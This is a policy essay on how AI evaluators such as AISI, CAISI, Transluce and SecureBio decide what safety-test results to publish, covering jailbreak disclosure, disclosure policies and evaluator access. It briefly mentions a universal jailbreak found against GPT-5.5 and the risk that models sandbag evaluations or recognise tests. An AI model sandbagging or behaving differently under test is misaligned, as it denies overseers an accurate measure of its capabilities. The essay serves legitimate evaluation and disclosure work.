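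AISI can disclose that a safeguard fails without explaining how to defeat it. For example, it announced that its experts had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. This gave customers and officials a rough idea of how much protection the safeguards offered, but attackers learned only that such a jailbreak existed and how quickly experts could find one.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the jailbreak before launch, but that AISI could not properly check the final version of the safeguards. Disclosing this limit was equally useful, because readers who knew only about the jailbreak and the repair might have assumed that the government had confirmed the repair.

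Resources explain only part of the difference between the two countries. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. CAISI has about $15 million this year, some of it a loan. But a smaller budget doesn't explain an order to stop publishing, and a small office can publish a short report on work it has already done.

Neither country has a settled rule for what to release. Evaluators discussing reports on third-party tests noted a tension between openness about methods and the risk of helping others reproduce a dangerous capability. According to AISI, they did not settle what to share.

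### Arguments for secret and for public results

Classified testing lets government testers use secret knowledge of how hostile states attack and where real systems are weak, which they could never put into a public benchmark. Tasks that stay on a classified network are also unlikely to end up in a model's training data. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none, and scores from these versions show roughly what a thief would get by stealing the weights, so a foreign intelligence service could use a detailed public ranking to choose which company to target.

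Budd accepts part of this case. He praises the NSA's expertise and wants CAISI to work alongside it. But he objects to losing the published research, which he says helps other researchers and American AI companies, and he asks the administration to allow publication "to the extent possible". He also values CAISI's reports for showing the public how Chinese models compare with US ones. This last argument, about competition, could support publishing only about foreign models. Readers would then have trouble telling whether a weakness was peculiar to the Chinese model or common to all models.

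The scientific argument for publishing results is that secrecy prevents the people best placed to notice a mistake from correcting it. For example, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench in its assessment of that model, but at 24% in its report on Kimi K3. The difference may come from a change in the set-up or the scoring, and it doesn't alter the ranking. Because both numbers are public, a reader can notice the difference and ask about it. If both had been classified and the second had been far higher, an official might have read the increase as a jump in Chinese capability.

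*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". The same objection applies to a secret assessment that leads the government to restrict a model, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. Secrecy also keeps results from most defenders. The rural hospitals and community banks the order is meant to help do not employ people with security clearances.

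Many of these arguments concern different material, so they conflict less than they seem to. Security is a strong reason to withhold test tasks, elicitation techniques and the scores of unreleased models. It is a weak reason to withhold the approximate capability level of a model that anyone can already buy, along with the number of attempts and the margin of error. A government could classify the first group and publish the second. The hazards that Shevlane and colleagues describe therefore justify careful editing, but not stopping publication altogether.

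### How Transluce sorts its findings

Independent evaluators have begun to write down rules for what they publish and what they withhold. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco, adopted its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026. The policy distinguishes security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws.

A finding counts as a security vulnerability if someone can reproduce it, nearly everyone agrees that it is undesirable, it could soon give attackers meaningful uplift in doing concrete harm, and a specific technical fix is feasible. This covers ordinary software defects and a small minority of jailbreaks, such as universal ones or those that unlock help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Transluce generally tells the developer about a vulnerability first. If the system is already public, it normally waits no more than 60 days before telling everyone else,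 unless both sides agree to extend this while the developer works on a fix in good faith. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same problem.

For behavioural flaws such as flattery, manipulation, hate speech and the ability to recognise tests, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether delaying publication would make the public safer. If a chatbot encourages users' delusions, for instance, immediate publication may be safer, because a month's delay leaves those users at risk and publishing reveals very little that criminals could use.

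A dangerous capability is hard to classify. If Transluce found that a model could write working browser exploits on request, the finding would not be a security vulnerability, because there is no specific fix, and it would not really be a behavioural flaw either. A universal jailbreak of an open-weight model is hard to classify for the same reason.

The policy's exceptions deal with part of this problem. Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially about systems that nobody can patch, or give the developer more detail than it gives the public. It may also keep back some of its attack prompts so it can later check whether a fix works in general or only blocks the examples it sent. It may give no advance notice to developers that retaliate against researchers or have no reasonable disclosure policy protecting researchers. The exceptions don't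 specify which government agency or group of defenders should hear about a capability first, which is what the 2024 proposal was mainly meant to settle.

### The AEF-1 standard

Transluce designed its policy to meet AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes the forum as a network of leading independent evaluation organisations that work in the public interest. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations. Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they discover.

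SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write AEF-1, explains how it applies the rest of the standard. It asks developers for a version of the model close to the one they will release, and for another without safety filters or safety training. In its public report, it states which versions it received and whether this access was sufficient. It sometimes accepts money from companies to cover testing costs, but never on condition of a particular result, and it discloses whether it received such funding.

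SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information for removal, but they can't remove unfavourable results. SecureBio also withholds biological details that would be dangerous to publish, which it identifies using a reference set of requests that models should refuse, advice from outside experts, or both. If it removes anything, it tells readers whether the omission materially affects the conclusions.

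SecureBio also protects its tests from developers. It gives companies summary scores rather than results for each task, and keeps a separate set of tasks that no outsider sees. If a model does much better on the tasks that others have seen than on the private set, SecureBio has reason to suspect that the model was exposed to those tasks before. Where it considers disclosure appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the company's to prevent others from quoting its findings out of context.

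Evaluators wrote the AEF-1 standard for themselves, so it can commit SecureBio to asking for a model without safeguards, but it can't make a developer supply one. Transluce's policy allows for confidentiality agreements that prevent Transluce from following its usual practice. In those cases, Transluce promises only to keep to the spirit of the policy, and readers of a report may not know how much an agreement has kept out of it.

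### Access and independence

Outside evaluators usually have limited time, technical information and access to the model. Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, cites METR's warning that the set-up for its early test of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". Testers who can only query a model see its answers but can't examine its internal activity or retrain it.

Evaluators can more easily turn down a developer's money than do without its cooperation. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies give it free access to their models. Some dependence is unavoidable, since nobody can test an unreleased model without its developer's help. A developer could punish a harsh report by offering less access next time, and the evaluator would have no legal remedy.

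CAISI, a government tester, doesn't need the developers' money, but its leadership depends on the White House. According to Transformer, the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of the centre in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, as Khanna noted in his letter. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the suspension of Fable 5, but Transformer concluded that the evaluation had little influence on the decision.

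Members of Congress have proposed giving CAISI a firmer legal basis. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write its role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill, would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license independent auditors. Leading developers would have to hire one of these auditors but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. Neither bill had become law when Transformer described them in July.

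The European Commission has stronger powers because the EU's AI Act lets it demand access to a model. The Future of Life Institute welcomed provisions specifying that this access includes inspecting a system's internal state and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. An evaluator with that much access could check for sandbagging by retraining the model, which METR could not do with o3.
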